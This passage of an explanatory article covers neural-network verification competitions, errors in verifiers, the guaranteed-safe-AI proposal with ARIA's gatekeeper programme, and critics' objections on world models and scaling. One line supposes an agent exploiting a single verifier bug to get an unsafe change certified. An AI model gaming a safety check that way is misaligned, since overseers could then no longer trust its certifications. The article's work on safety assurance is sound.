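A plain ball would show almost as steep a drop as the one from 87% to below 1%, because in many dimensions most of a cube's volume lies near its corners. The percentages are therefore a weaker measure of the method's quality than they seem. They still matter in practice, because a system with eight variables has to start in a small part of its allowed states, and a learner that explores the rest has no guarantee there.

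### Errors in the verifiers themselves

An agent may need only one bug in the checker to get an unsafe change certified, and errors were common in the competition. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen tools, though most of these errors came from one new tool with a bug in how it reported counterexamples. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems and received one penalty, on a benchmark whose designers had deliberately hidden counterexamples.

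Some errors come from arithmetic. Many verifiers prove properties of a model of the network that uses exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds its calculations. The two can disagree close to the boundary of a property. The organisers therefore fixed one software version as the reference and accepted violations of up to 0.0001 without penalty, but they say that no rule of this kind makes borderline cases independent of the implementation.

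In the long term, the organisers want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. A gate could then rely on the small checker instead of a large verifier, which would also make it safer to use verifiers written by AI. Two people had Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, write the second-place tool, Vibecheck, over two months. It scored 2,278.6 points against the winner's 2,344.0, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it.

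### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this style of assurance from controllers to advanced AI. Its framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, which others can inspect, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm. The paper ranks possible versions of each part by strength, so a developer could start with a weak version and improve it.

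The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency based its Safeguarded AI programme, announced in 2024 with £59 million in funding, on the same idea. The programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses world models and proofs to limit the risks of other AI agents in a particular field.

The strongest argument for this approach is that a gatekeeper can work as a safety filter, so nobody has to verify a large network's weights. The difficulty then depends on how many variables the world model has and how well they describe the field. Proponents also expect AI to do much of the work of writing models and finding proofs, while people and simple programs check the result. Vibecheck's second place supports part of this expectation, since it shows that AI can write a competitive verifier. However, that task has a clear score, unlike writing a correct model of a hospital.

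Critics' first objection concerns the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, not the physical world, so the most we can hope for is a guarantee about a rough approximation of the world over a short time. On this view, the most dangerous outcomes involve biology, human behaviour and societies, which no existing model describes accurately enough.

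Researchers who build certificates acknowledge the second difficulty, size. Ladner and colleagues write that neural network verification "remains an open problem, despite significant efforts over the last years". Kushwaha and Biron write that moving to systems with many variables, or with variables that the controller cannot observe, "remains the dominant scalability barrier". The paper on the ring system says that high-dimensional verification "remains an open challenge". They are describing the tools that the proposals would rely on, and none of them opposes the proposals.

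Dalrymple and colleagues state that their guarantee holds relative to the world model, and Dickson does not dispute proofs about mathematical objects. They disagree about whether people can write models that are both simple enough to prove things about and accurate enough for the proofs to matter.

The answer probably differs by field. A power grid is one of the better candidates because it has physical laws and measured quantities. Even there, the competition's problems cover only whether a network's single prediction keeps the physical constraints within a tolerance when the load changes slightly, and the benchmark's designers say that these changes do not exactly match physical laws. A guarantee for an operating grid would also have to hold indefinitely after that prediction takes effect.

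An AI agent that works on a computer is harder to describe. One gigabyte of memory has about eight billion binary variables, while the largest safety certificates in the competition covered six variables. A designer can choose a much coarser description, as Soni did with 291 states, but it then supports only properties that can be stated in its terms, which may not include whether an action harms someone. According to the tutorial by Wang and colleagues on safety certificates, designers choose their tools mainly by the number of state variables and whether they have explicit equations, and when they can only run the system as a black box, the natural choice is a certificate learned by trial and error. Such a certificate may be useful, but a verifier can't check it against the system's equations because nobody has them.

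### Results that would settle the question of size

The critics' claim about scaling would be easy to track. Ladner and colleagues already suggest benchmarks that measure progress from year to year. One such series could keep the task fixed and raise only the number of state variables, for instance from 6 to 12, 24 and 48. Each tool would have to prove that the condition holds throughout a useful region and output the proof for an independent checker. If the number of state variables in the largest solved case doubled every year or two, the scaling limit would be temporary. If it stayed near six while results on images kept improving, certificates for learned controllers would remain limited to small machines or to simplified descriptions of large ones.

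The proposals for guaranteed safe AI need a different kind of evidence, because a larger proof about a poor model would not help them. A convincing demonstration would use a real service, such as part of an electricity network, with a published world model, specification and bound on the probability of harm. The AI system would run the service for a few years while its policy kept changing, and outside teams would look for harmful events that the specification allows or the model excludes. If the bound held, that would answer the critics for that field. Repeated harm from causes missing in the model would support the critics, even if every proof was correct.
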